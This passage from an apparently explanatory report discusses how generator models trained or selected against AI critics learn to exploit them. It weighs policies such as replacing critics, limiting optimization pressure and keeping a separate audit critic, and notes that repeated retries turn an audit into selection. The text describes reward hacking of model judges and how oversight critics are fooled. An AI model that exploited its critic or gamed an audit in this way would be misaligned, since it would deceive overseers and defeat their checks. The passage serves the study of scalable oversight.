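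Neither study of AI researchers shows how a weaker critic would have done on the same work. A direct test would give critics of different strengths the same set of papers, some sound and some with known flaws. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to build such a set. One team could hide errors in papers for another team to find, or researchers could use finished projects whose results are too recent for the model to have learned. To test exploitation, researchers would also need to train a generator against each critic, or use the critic to select among the generator's outputs, and then measure the error rates again.

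### What each explanation would have developers do

If exploitation depends on the capability gap, developers should replace the critic with each new generator. This would weaken the case for a trusted older model, since each replacement would have a shorter record of use. The evidence for this policy is weak. Wang's planned comparisons went against the gap explanation, but they didn't include a critic weaker than its generator, where the policy would matter most.

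If exploitation depends on the critic's own quality, developers should invest in better critics and replace a critic when its measured errors rise, regardless of its age. Even an honest, trusted critic is a poor overseer if it misses most flaws. The evidence that exploitation depends on critic quality is moderate. Better critics usually resisted exploitation for longer, but accuracy on a fixed test was often misleading, so developers would have to measure the critic on the generator's current work.

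If exploitation depends on optimization pressure, developers should limit training and selection against the critic, and keep a separate critic for audits. This policy has the strongest support. Kenton and colleagues report that a generator trained alone against their model judge learned to exploit it in every setup they tried, and they suspect that any fixed source of reward would fail under strong optimization. Some critics in other experiments did hold up under training, but developers can limit the pressure without knowing in advance which critics will do so. Limiting it also reduces the risk from repeated attempts.

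Some evidence suggests that a separate audit critic would help. Wang showed wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen critics to a 3-billion-parameter Llama critic that had not been used in the training. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen critic were hardly more convincing to the Llama critic than ordinary wrong answers. Those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen critics were more convincing, with a fooled fraction between 0.07 and 0.36. Transfer was stronger in Zhou's experiments, so an audit critic is useful but not safe to rely on alone.

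If a developer responds to a failed audit by changing the training and trying again until the audit critic approves, the audit becomes another round of selection. A critic that wrongly passes 5% of bad models has a 64% chance of passing at least one in 20 tries.

Human experts could check the audit by examining a random sample of accepted results. In the example where the false positive rate rises from 16% to 47%, experts who examined 50 accepted results would expect to find about 28 sound ones before the rise and 15 after it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But this checking is slow. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because careful grading takes experts days.
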